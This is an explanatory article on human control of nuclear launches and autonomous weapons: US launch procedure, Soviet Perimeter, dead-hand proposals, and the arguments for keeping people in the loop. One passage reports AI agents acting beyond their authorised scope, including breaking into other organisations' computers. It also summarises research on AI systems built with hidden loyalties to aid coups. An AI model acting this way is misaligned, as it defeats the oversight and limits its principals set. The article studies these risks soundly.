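# Human control of nuclear weapons and of autonomous military AI

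## What does human control of a weapon consist of?

Human control of a weapon means that people decide when to use it and can direct or stop what it does. Nuclear-armed states say that a person must make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Armed forces have weapons and software that find targets by computer, increasingly with artificial intelligence (AI), and states disagree about whether a person must approve each attack that uses them.

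Human control of a weapon can mean control of the decision to use force, of the information behind that decision, or of its execution, and a person can have one without the others. Control of the information includes judging whether a blip on a radar is a missile and determining which objects appear on a commander's screen as targets. Control of the execution covers everything between the order and the explosion. For example, a president with sole authority to order a strike would control the decision but very little else if warning of an enemy attack came from a computer that nobody checked and the order went straight to automatic launchers.

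### Nuclear command and control

The US military has separate terms for the authority over nuclear use and the systems that support it. *Nuclear command and control* is the authority, procedures and people through which a leader decides on nuclear use and has that decision carried out. *NC3* (nuclear command, control and communications) consists of the sensors, networks, command posts and procedures that make this possible. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) calls command and control the "ways" and NC3 the "means".

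Human control of US nuclear weapons relies on nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3), which some estimates put at 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Making the decision is only one of the five functions that Cortino and Murphy (2026) list for these systems in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*. The others are monitoring the situation, planning, directing the forces, and keeping them trained and ready.

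In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper and to President Truman's wish to keep atomic bombs out of the hands of overeager generals. The Congressional Research Service explains in a brief on launch authority that the president need not consult anyone and that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order.

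### How a US launch would proceed

Planners designed the procedure for a surprise missile attack. Missiles launched from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast perhaps half that. If the president wants to respond before the missiles land, every step described below has to be finished within that time.

Satellites with infrared sensors detect the exhaust plume of a large missile almost at once. Ground stations relay the data to NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado; Strategic Command in Omaha, which runs US nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes rule-based programs that do some of the early sorting. They identify a launch and its trajectory, then pass the result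 to human operators for validation.

Those operators are the first people who can stop the sequence. Warning teams at NORAD and Strategic Command report how confident they are that an attack is under way, and a low rating can keep the alarm from going any higher. They look for agreement between two sensors that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. This check takes time because the radars may not detect an intercontinental missile until about ten minutes after launch. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that confidence can be very high but that absolute certainty hardly exists.

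If the warning holds up, increasingly senior officials join an emergency conference until one of them, typically the secretary of defense or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asks for the president. In a massive surprise attack, the head of Strategic Command or the duty officer at the command centre would probably call in the president immediately. Anyone in this chain can therefore delay the process by asking for more evidence, though a large attack leaves little time for that. Once the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the call becomes a formal decision conference. Advisers can argue for waiting, but the president can ignore them or decide without those who cannot be reached in time.

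By some estimates, the president has less than ten minutes to take all this in and choose. The options include doing nothing until the attack lands and launching before the radar data arrive. A military aide who is always close by carries the "football", a briefcase with communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options, which one former aide compared to a breakfast menu. The president may also ask for a plan that is not in the book, but planners can quickly plan only a small strike, and lawyers still have to review it.

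To give the order, the president reads out a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit". This code, popularly called the "nuclear codes", only proves that the caller is the president and does not fire the missiles. The command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted text of reportedly about 150 characters that contains the strike plan, the launch time, codes that show the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. That step might take a minute.

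The officers who receive the order are the last people with both the information and the standing to question it. Military law obliges them to refuse an illegal order, and a nuclear strike, like any other, must comply with the law of armed conflict. It is disputed how much of a safeguard this duty is in practice. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle he could not imagine officers at the command centre simply going along with an illegal order, though he conceded it was theoretically possible. The Congressional Research Service judges that legal doubts would more likely lead to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

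Launch crews receive the message within seconds. They open a safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each. The two officers in a crew turn their keys at the same moment, which counts as one vote to launch. Two votes fire the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if three crews refused. On a submarine, the launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain and the navigation officer. Land-based missiles can launch within about two minutes of the order reaching the crews, and submarine missiles within about 15. Nobody can recall or disarm either type of missile once it is in flight.

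A crew in a bunker can establish that an order is authentic, but it has almost no way to know whether the order is lawful, let alone wise, because the message does not include the president's reasons. So although many people take part in a launch, most of them control only its execution.

If the president initiates the call with no attack under way, the steps are the same but there is no deadline. Kehler said he would first have asked his operations centre why the president was calling about nuclear weapons at all, and then asked the president for more information. Officials have twice tried to add a check. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried about Richard Nixon's state of mind, told officers to come to him or Henry Kissinger before acting on a nuclear order. Near the end of Donald Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, asked officers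 to call him if such an order came. Neither instruction was binding. Milley later wrote to Congress that the chairman belongs to the "chain of communication" and not to the chain of command for a launch.

### The always/never problem

Control of a nuclear weapon has to meet two demands that can conflict. *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of a Department of Defense handbook, requires that a weapon always detonate on its intended target when the president authorises it, and never detonate otherwise. But a lock that stops a thief from using a weapon can also stop a crew that has lost contact with headquarters. A department directive on nuclear surety forbids making decisions about a weapon's safety, security or control without considering their effect on the other two.

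In the 1950s the United States had poor early warning and no reliable way to get an order to its forces quickly. President Eisenhower therefore gave certain commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, first in air defence and then in response to other major attacks when they could not reach him in time. From 1957 to 1968 standing orders also provided for a "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. Delegation made it more likely that US forces could respond to an attack, but it also raised the risk of a nuclear war the president had not chosen. In January 1961 McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to President Kennedy, warned him that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach him might start a thermonuclear war on his own initiative. Better communications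 and warning later allowed presidents to take the authority back, and the last such formal permission Knight-Boyle has found ended in 1992.

Several devices and routines serve the "never" side:

- *Permissive action links* are locks built into the weapon system. The U.S. Air Force, in its nuclear doctrine, describes them as mechanical systems that prevent anyone from arming or firing a weapon before entering an authorised code.
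- Under the *two-person rule* no individual may be alone with a weapon or carry out a critical step alone. The paired launch keys apply the same idea to firing.
- *Authentication codes* let each link in the chain check the one above it. The biscuit identifies the president to the command centre, and the sealed cards let crews verify the message.
- Personnel reliability programmes monitor the people who work with the weapons.

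Some of these locks came late. Until 1997, when the Pentagon finished fitting a coded control device to its submarine missiles, crews at sea still had some technical ability to launch without contact with the national leadership. Procedure and training kept them from doing so.

The "always" requirement has its own equipment, much of it duplicate. An airborne command centre can take over if an attack destroys the main one, and another type of aircraft can fire the land-based missiles if their control bunkers are out of action. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026), a study of an instruction released under freedom-of-information law, reports that Strategic Command's reliability figures include the probability that crews receive a valid order "and perform all necessary actions to commit a nuclear weapon when directged". By that measure, an officer's refusal to carry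 out a valid order counts as a system failure, just as a broken radio does.

None of these safeguards protects against a bad decision by the president. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War* explains that past reforms addressed rogue commanders and mistakes in silos, submarines and bombers, while current proposals mostly address the risk of an unwise first strike. Locks and codes guarantee that a launch follows the president's order, but whether that order is well informed and well judged depends on the few people who speak to the president beforehand.

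### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms for human control of conventional weapons refer to a loop, the cycle of finding a target, choosing to attack it and attacking. With a *human in the loop*, a person must select and authorise each action before the system takes it. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human *out of the loop*, the system acts unsupervised.

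The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) uses a slightly different test, classifying weapons by who selects the target. A *semi-autonomous weapon system* engages only targets that an operator has selected. The standard example is a "fire and forget" guided missile. The pilot chooses an enemy aircraft and launches the missile, which then steers itself without further human control. It still counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, because a person chose the target.

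Some missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The Pentagon also classes these as semi-autonomous, provided crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the chosen target when it switches on. The label thus depends partly on how people use the missile. The operator may also choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks, but a weapon does not qualify as semi-autonomous if the operator chooses only a model of tank and lets the weapon search for examples.

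An *autonomous weapon system* is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A warship's close-in defence gun fits the definition when it runs in automatic mode, tracking incoming missiles and firing at them faster than a sailor could. A sailor can switch it off, so there is a human on the loop, and the Pentagon calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". It is autonomous all the same. Its operators are supposed to be able to end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, which is a demanding condition when the engagement lasts a few seconds. (The directive exempts many defensive systems of this kind from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass.)

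If a drone searched an area for enemy radars and dived on any it found, with no link to an operator, the human would be out of the loop. Someone would still have chosen the area, the time and the type of target. That decision is earlier and more general than a decision to strike a particular radar, and much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about how early and how general it should be allowed to be.

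*Decision support* is software that sorts information, predicts or recommends, and leaves the decision to a person. The Israeli military's "Gospel" is an example from conventional warfare. Mishra and Reiner describe it as a system that processes battlefield data to produce tactical recommendations. It influences decisions through the information it gives people and does not fire weapons itself. The main hazard is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

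The missile-warning programs at the start of the nuclear launch sequence are also decision support, as is Pathfinder, a NORAD system that merges data from more than 300 sensors into one picture. In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. "Human in the loop" is broader here than it usually is for conventional weapons, because it covers the information the president receives and the execution of the decision as well as the decision itself, but the promise doesn't specify how much the human has to check.

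## Why would nuclear weapons need people when AI systems might not?

The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari contrasts AI with the atom bomb in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview with Noema magazine. "You invent an atom bomb, you decide which cities to bomb," he says, but once you invent an AI, "the AI starts to make the decisions". At Davos in January 2026, he compared AI to a knife that can decide by itself whether to cut salad or commit murder, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*.

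Harari means this as a warning about AI in general and doesn't discuss launch procedures. Combined with the facts of nuclear command and control, his contrast leads to an argument about safeguards:

1. A nuclear warhead does nothing until people order a launch, transmit the order and execute it.
2. Every use of a nuclear weapon therefore passes through people who can refuse.
3. An AI system can sense its surroundings, choose an action and carry it out without an operator.
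4. So safeguards that depend on people in the chain do not carry over to AI systems.

If this is right, the two-person rule, the warning teams' confidence ratings and an officer's duty to refuse an illegal order would offer little guidance for controlling military AI, because they all depend on a person having to act before anything happens.

### Three meanings of "need"

People who say that nuclear weapons need human operators may mean any of these:

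- *Technical need*: the weapon will not work without people.
- *Strategic need*: the weapon might work without people, but states are safer with people in the chain.
- *Moral or legal need*: using the weapon is unacceptable unless a person is responsible for it, however well a machine would perform.

The claims that a warhead does nothing until people act and that an AI system can act without an operator are both about whether people are technically necessary. Neither shows that people's ability to refuse is valuable. If a launch requires people, they can block it, but that is a safeguard only if their refusals tend to prevent disasters or crimes. The argument needs this strategic or moral claim to reach a conclusion about safeguards.

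These senses of "need" are easy to confuse. An AI system that can attack without an operator does not technically need one, but that does not settle whether states would be as safe without the operator or whether the attack would be acceptable. The same technical fact can also lead people to opposite policies. A commander short of staff may see it as permission to remove the operator, while Harari sees it as a reason for alarm.

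The same slip occurs in discussions of nuclear weapons. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast conversation, the former White House official Chris McGuire says that a human has to make the decision to start using nuclear weapons, because nobody has used them in war since 1945 and doing so could have consequences nobody wants. This requirement is strategic, and perhaps moral, and has nothing to do with whether a missile would launch without a human decision.

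### Could a nuclear weapon launch without people?

Engineers could fully automate nuclear launches by connecting warning sensors to the launchers. Satellites and software already do the early detection, and a key switch works the same way whether an officer or a motor turns it. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the US National Security Council, says in the same conversation that the United States could have fed a nuclear war plan into a computer long ago, without any AI. The Soviet Union did build a partly automatic system for retaliation.

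The technical need for people is therefore a design choice. McGuire, a former American official, says states have chosen differently because Russia does not trust its people to use the weapons and so automated, while the United States is confident that its officers will carry out a president's order. He cites no evidence for his view of Russian motives. Stated accurately, the first premise is that the United States has built its forces so that a warhead does nothing until people act. A government could reverse that choice and remove the safeguard.

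Comparing a warhead with an AI system is also odd, because a warhead is an explosive device that doesn't choose its target, while an AI system could control weapons, including nuclear ones. The useful comparison is between people and machines as controllers of the same weapon.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists eight ways AI could enter nuclear systems, from research and maintenance to planning and advice for the president. One of them, the direction of forces, ranges from more resilient communications to fully automated launch authority. Participants thought that the risk varied greatly with the use, and that it was unhelpful to be simply for or against AI in nuclear systems.

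Vaddi describes a case between those extremes, in which a president approves a plan to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and autonomous weapons already in the region then find and hit the targets without anyone approving each strike. A person would still have decided to use nuclear weapons, but nobody further down the chain of command could refuse to carry out the decision. Vaddi says no US nuclear delivery system has such autonomy today, though planners thirty years from now may see benefits in it. McGuire would rule out fully autonomous nuclear delivery systems for the foreseeable future, partly because they might add little to the missiles and crewed systems that states already have.

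### Can an AI system act without people?

Some scholars reject Harari's description of AI. Anoush Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, calls his way of thinking erroneous and increasingly dominant, and argues that AI is a tool. But the argument about safeguards doesn't depend on calling AI an agent. It requires only that a system can select and engage a target with no further human action, as a close-in defence gun in automatic mode already does. Calling the gun a tool is a useful reminder that people built it, installed it and switched it on, and that they can be held responsible, but the gun can still fire at its next target without anyone's approval.

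Harari overstates the novelty, though, when he says that every earlier technology was a tool in human hands. A landmine kills without anybody deciding whom. AI agents are new because they can do a much wider range of things. A mine has one response to one trigger, while an agent with a goal can find steps towards it that nobody listed in advance. In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Those agents were not weapons, but their behaviour is evidence that a limit set at the start does not always hold once a system chooses its own steps.

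"Without an operator" can describe two different situations. In one, a commander gives an order and machines carry it out, so the commander no longer needs subordinates. A human still makes the decision, but humans no longer control its execution. In the other, the machine does something that nobody ordered, so the decision isn't made by a human either.

Harari worries mainly about machines that nobody controls. He points out that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, while powerful subordinates killed, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. A dictator who adopts AI, he says, takes on a far more powerful subordinate. The recent work on coups discussed below is based on the opposite worry, that machines will obey a few people too well. Making machines more obedient helps keep them from exceeding their orders, but increases the danger when the orders themselves are harmful.

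#### Power, chips and maintenance

One objection to this contrast is that AI systems need people too, because they run on electricity, chips and networks that people make and maintain. *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, calls chips and the tools for making them the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI. Harari likewise says that the most brilliant physicist in the world cannot build an atom bomb alone, because she needs miners, engineers, builders and the farmers who feed them all. In industrial effort, AI may depend on people more than the bomb did. The Federation of American Scientists puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at under $50 billion and current capital investment in AI data centres at over $400 billion.

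This kind of dependence gives people some influence over whether a weapon exists, but very little over how anyone uses it. Uranium miners have no say in a launch, and power station engineers have no say in which targets a drone attacks. If a state cannot get chips or spare parts, its drone fleet will shrink over months or years, but a drone already in the air, with a charged battery and its software on board, will still finish its attack.

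Cutting the power works faster against a model that runs in a data centre, if people know which computers it is using and can do without them. Asked whether companies could pull the plug on AI that had become too powerful, Harari answered "Only on a very small scale", according to Noema's *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*. He expects AI to take the form of millions of agents spread through banks, companies and armies, and a government could hardly shut them all down without shutting down much else. Dependence on infrastructure therefore constrains military AI, but it is a poor substitute for a person who can stop a particular attack.

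Military AI also changes who could refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' roundtable noted that governments developed nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies lead AI research. Some of the people military AI depends on are therefore outside the armed forces and have no duty to follow a commander's orders.

### How much is refusal worth?

Every US nuclear launch passes through people who can refuse, but this safeguard is easy to overrate. A launch from a squadron of land-based missiles needs the votes of only two of its five crews. Suppose each crew independently had an even chance of refusing. The launch would fail only if four or five crews refused, which happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely combinations, or about 19% of the time. If each crew had a one-in-ten chance of refusing, the launch would fail less than once in 2,000 attempts.

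US officials do not treat refusal by launch crews as the main protection, and Strategic Command counts it as a failure in its reliability figures. Vaddi acknowledges the stories of Cold War officers who held back during false alarms, but says that nuclear-armed states have since built systems that don't rely on one person deciding not to turn a key. McGuire goes further and argues for keeping people because they will follow the order, so the United States would gain little from automating its chain of command. On that reasoning, a launch crew is there to carry out the order reliably, which is nearly the opposite of a safeguard. Refusal is more valuable near the start of the sequence, among the warning teams and the president's advisers.

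Ordinary armies and police forces depend much more on human cooperation. To occupy a city or suppress a protest movement, a government needs thousands of people who can see what they are doing and to whom. Amodei argues that this limits how repressive autocracies can be, because the people who carry out their orders often have limits to their cruelty. His main fear about autonomous weapons is that there will be too few "fingers on the button", with a handful of people able to run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. He thinks democracies are at risk too, because AI tools need so few people to operate them that leaders could get around the safeguards against turning the armed forces on their own population.

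Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. People who seize power have always needed others to help them, or at least to stand aside, and a coup can collapse when soldiers do neither. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle. The paper describes three routes: a leader might openly deploy AI systems loyal to him personally, someone might build hidden loyalties into systems that the state then adopts, or a small group might have sole access to the most capable AI. The argument is a forecast about systems more capable than those armies use now, and no coup of this kind has happened yet.

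The Forethought work suggests that premise 2 matters more for conventional forces than for nuclear ones. A nuclear launch needs few people, who have minutes to act and little information. Repression needs many people over a long time, which gives them more chances to refuse, and autonomous weapons could take over their jobs.

#### The case for obedient machines

Subordinates also disobey lawful orders. Soldiers have killed prisoners they had orders to protect, and officers have overthrown elected governments. Bundy's warning to Kennedy concerned the same danger in the nuclear forces. A military coup is large-scale disobedience, so machines that obeyed only the lawful government would make one harder. Such machines would also seem to help with both halves of the always/never problem, since they would neither refuse an authorised launch nor carry out an unauthorised one.

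This is a serious argument for automation, but it depends on the machine being able to recognise lawful authority. A computer can check a code, but it is much harder to check whether the person with the code holds office legitimately or whether the order is legal. During a coup, the two sides dispute who holds legitimate authority. If the rightful leader gives an authentic order that is criminal or disastrous, any protection has to come from people, because an obedient machine would carry the order out.

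Designers could try to build machines that refuse some orders. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI systems assisting with coups. That could help, and a well-designed system might refuse more consistently than a frightened young officer. But copies of a program would tend to give the same answer to the same order, so replacing five launch crews with five copies would not preserve five independent judgments. Anyone who could change the program could change all five votes at once. To make five human crews obey, a leader has to persuade, deceive or replace them, and others may notice.

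### Do the strategic reasons carry over?

Even if nuclear weapons need people only because they were designed that way, states may have good reasons to design military AI the same way. One reason is to slow decisions down. A panellist at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that diplomacy and other human channels can calm a nuclear crisis by making states act more slowly and with more restraint. This is one expert's judgment, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the weapon being nuclear. A clash between two fleets of autonomous ships could also escalate before governments had time to talk.

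However, waiting for a human decision can put a military at a disadvantage, and how much depends on the weapon. McGuire thinks the disadvantage is small for the first use of nuclear weapons. The president has a very stressful few minutes to decide, and the United States has planned extensively for an attack that kills its leaders, so he thinks removing the human decision would add substantial risk for minimal benefit. He finds the case of autonomous conventional weapons much less clear and doubts that a military could simply renounce them. Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, gives the example of a drone fleet that could search a whole country for missile launchers and destroy them. A state that made each drone wait for approval might lose to one that did not.

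The strategic case for a human decision therefore depends on how much harm an error would do compared with a delay. When a gun is defending a ship against an incoming missile, there is no time for a person to approve the shot. An attack on a building that has stood in the same place for years can nearly always wait, so the argument for human control of nuclear weapons applies well there, even though the damage would be far smaller.

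Another difficulty with AI is deciding where to require human approval. Nuclear procedure is built around one recognisable event, the decision to launch. Harari, in *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, says that everyone could easily imagine the main nuclear threat, whereas AI creates hundreds of threatening scenarios, many of them hard to imagine. The roundtable drew a similar distinction between the well-understood catastrophe of nuclear use and the uncertain, changing and widely spread risks of AI. If an AI agent takes thousands of small steps, its designers may not know beforehand which ones should wait for a person's approval. This supports the conclusion that nuclear safeguards do not carry over intact to AI, even if warheads could be launched automatically.

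Vaddi argues that the president should stay in charge because nuclear use is "inherently a political decision". A military analysis might indicate that a strike would destroy its targets and force the enemy to surrender, but be wrong about whether the enemy's people would fight on. The president has to weigh such matters using personal experience and feelings. Schneider gives the example of a computer that predicts with 97% certainty that a bomb will kill Iran's supreme leader but cannot predict who will succeed him or whether unrest will follow.

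Much of this reasoning is about competence, which can change. Schneider says he would already always choose a Waymo self-driving car over an average human driver, and he expects AI to do much intelligence and targeting work better than a sleep-deprived 25-year-old within five or ten years. Vaddi replies that this is probably right, but that people will still make the final decision because the leaders and populations on the other side are people too. His argument is weaker if machines become good at predicting how people behave, and he allows that they might. The moral claim, that a strike without a responsible person is wrong in itself, does not depend on how well machines perform.

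## Could a machine be trusted to launch nuclear weapons?

The Soviet Union came closer than any other state to automating nuclear retaliation. Its Perimeter system, also known as Dead Hand, entered service in January 1985 and was meant to ensure nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the national leadership. Soviet planners feared such an attack because accurate American missiles launched from submarines near the coast would have reached Moscow with only minutes of warning.

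### How Perimeter worked

The journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, interviewed Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who had helped to develop the system. By Yarynich's account it worked in four steps:

1. In a crisis, a senior official switched the system on. Until then it lay dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors monitored Soviet soil for nuclear explosions.
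3. If the sensors registered one, the system tested its links to the war room of the General Staff. If the links worked, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passed with no further signs of attack, it shut down, because somebody was presumably alive to order a counterattack.
4. If the links were dead, launch authority passed at once to whoever was on duty in a deep bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

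The officers in the bunker could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles, to bombers and, through relays, to submarines. The United States had command rockets too, but Perimeter was unusual because it combined them with sensors and an automatic transfer of authority.

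On this account, Perimeter automated the delegation of launch authority but left the launch to people. *Bad Idea*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also says that the system could not launch weapons itself. But the officers in the bunker would have found it hard to refuse. Thompson describes a soldier trained to follow checklists, alone underground, with every sign that an enemy has just destroyed his homeland. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do in that position, Yarynich answered, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

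Other insiders have contradicted this description. In interviews in the early 1990s, Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, described a system that would launch every missile automatically once someone had activated it. Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party defence adviser, said the system was working by the early 1980s but was not completely automatic. Two others, Andrian Danilevich and Viktor Surikov, said the Soviets had considered an automatic trigger and rejected it. According to the historian David Hoffman, Soviet designers drew up a fully automatic machine, decided it was crazy and built a version with three duty officers instead. This would reconcile much of the testimony, since some witnesses may have been describing the plan and others the system that the Soviets built.

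Nobody outside Russia can say with confidence how automatic the system is today. Thompson told ABC News, in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?*, that the system was still in place in 2009 but on lower alert. Yarynich said the Russians kept upgrading it, and he was unsure what kind of switch the officers now had.

Thompson argues, in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009), that the Soviets also built Perimeter "to deter themselves". Without it, a leader who received an uncertain report of incoming missiles might have felt forced to *launch on warning*, meaning after sensors report an attack but before it lands. With Perimeter, he could switch the system on and wait. If the report was false, nothing would explode, the links would stay up and the system would shut down. This would help explain why Moscow kept Perimeter secret, since it could reassure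 the leaders who knew about it even though a secret system cannot frighten an enemy. However, this explanation comes largely from people who worked on the system, and there is no public evidence that a Soviet leader ever used it this way in a crisis.

### A dead hand for the United States

In August 2019, two American deterrence specialists, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, made a more ambitious proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. Their argument starts from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s would have taken hours to reach the United States, and ballistic missiles cut that to half an hour or less. They quote a RAND engineer who says a hypersonic cruise missile, which flies at least five times the speed of sound, may strike six minutes after launch. A president might then be dead or have no time to decide, and an enemy who expected this might be tempted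 to attack.

Lowther and McGiffin consider four remedies for the shrinking time to respond to a nuclear attack. The United States could build forces that survive a first strike and retaliate afterwards, but this means accepting the deaths of many Americans and perhaps of the leadership. It could strike first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming, which they call antithetical to American values. It could put missiles near its adversaries' borders to subject them to the same pressure and push them towards arms control, but this fails if one of them refuses to negotiate. Or it could build an AI system that detects an attack, picks a response from options the president has already approved and directs the forces to carry it out. They admit that AI fails often and that there are no practice games of nuclear war for it to learn from, and say they mainly want somebody to address the shrinking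 response time.

Five years later, Lowther and McGiffin described the design in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would speed up the processing of warning data and show the president the response closest to the one chosen earlier. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to a response and authorise that response. The president could switch to automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary so. Several algorithms of different design would have to agree on each assessment, and a human would be brought in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin argue that this would improve on current practice, in which a president who has never taken part in a nuclear exercise has a few minutes to choose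 a response.

Choosing calmly in advance is probably better than choosing for the first time under attack, but manual mode alone would provide that benefit. In automatic mode, the president would also decide in advance how to respond to a certain attack, but software would determine whether that attack had come. Perimeter relied on evidence of nuclear explosions and dead communication links, which allowed a leader to wait for proof. The American dead hand would rely on sensor reports of missiles in flight, so in automatic mode it would launch on warning.

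### Is there really less time?

Luke O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that the new Russian weapons change little. A hypersonic glide vehicle, which rides up on a rocket and then glides unpredictably towards its target, takes longer to cover a long distance than an ordinary ballistic missile. Russia's Poseidon nuclear torpedo can threaten ports, but it cannot reach Strategic Command in Nebraska. Cruise missiles fired from submarines off the coast could hit Washington with little warning, as they could during the Cold War. In O'Brien's view, Russia wants these weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, a purpose President Vladimir Putin has discussed openly.

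Peter Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, disagrees about glide vehicles. He says they manoeuvre around sensors and so leave less than ten minutes for a decision. The two claims are partly about different sensors. A glide vehicle launched on a large rocket produces the same kind of hot plume as any other missile, so infrared satellites can detect the launch just as early. But it flies lower than a ballistic missile, so ground radar picks it up later. This leaves less time to confirm the satellite warning, and an automatic system could not confirm it any sooner than a person could, because it would need the same radar data.

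A more basic reply is that retaliation does not have to be fast. Submarines at sea can survive an attack on Washington and on the land-based missiles, and fire days later. O'Brien suggests several ways to keep the chain of command alive, including mobile command posts and mid-air refuelling for the president's aircraft. He also mentions the letter of last resort, a British practice in which the prime minister leaves sealed instructions aboard each missile submarine in case the government is destroyed. The letter serves a similar purpose to a dead hand, but the captain opens it only after looking for evidence that the government has gone. The argument for slower retaliation would be weaker if better sensors made submarines easy to find. McGuire, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that he is profoundly worried about that and would not count on submarines staying hidden over the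 next five to ten years.

McGuire nonetheless thinks the United States does not need a dead hand, though Russia may, because its chain of command might not hold after a strike on the leadership. His claim that Russia does not trust its own officers fits poorly with Yarynich's description of Perimeter, in which a handful of officers in a bunker made the final decision. The two countries' geography and mix of forces explain the difference at least as well. The Soviet Union kept most of its long-range warheads on land-based missiles, which are more exposed to a first strike than submarines.

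Thomas Schelling's work offers arguments for both sides. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* calls him perhaps the best-known strategic theorist of the Cold War in the United States. He is famous for arguing that a threat can become more believable when the person making it can no longer back down, and a dead hand is an extreme example. But in *Arms and Influence* (1966) he also argued that nothing is more dangerous in a military force than a premium on haste, meaning an advantage for the side that strikes first or responds fastest. If leaders have time to wait, a false alarm causes them brief distress and nothing worse. An automatic response to warning removes the chance to reconsider, even when the forces could have waited.

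### Threats that nobody can withdraw

Schelling's point about commitment also applies to aggression. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is believable enough without a machine, but a threat to *start* a nuclear war usually is not, because the threatener would suffer retaliation too. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz asked whether automation could make such a threat more believable. In a survey experiment, they presented more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public with an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030, in which Russia threatened to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO if NATO intervened. Some respondents read that people controlled the launch, and others that a computer would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO forces coming to Estonia's aid.

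Automation made members of the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. Members of parliament were nine points more likely to favour backing down, yet on average they did not find the automated threat more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that these politicians were less sure of their own estimates and backed down out of caution. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), the paper behind the article, also reports a second, harder test. Automation still made the threat more believable in that test, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant. So there is fairly good evidence that automation makes a nuclear threat sound more serious, but weaker evidence that it makes people give in. Answering a questionnaire is also very different from making the decision in a cabinet meeting.

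A government that wanted to exploit this effect would have to convince its enemy that the machine existed and was switched on. It would hardly publish the source code, since the enemy might find a weakness in it. Other governments would also know that it had a reason to bluff. Still, a mention of Dead Hand can get a reaction without any proof. In August 2025, after former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the system in an online exchange, Donald Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

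### Would any government delegate the launch?

Singer thinks no government will let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. He points out that there is no training data from nuclear wars and that adversaries could manipulate an AI system's inputs. Laws and international statements also stand in the way, though he grants that governments could change or ignore them. His main argument is that leaders who would not let a computer nominate a judge will not let one make the most important decision of their lives. He thinks autocrats are even less willing to share power. He adds that none of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals published by the Chinese military was for nuclear decisions.

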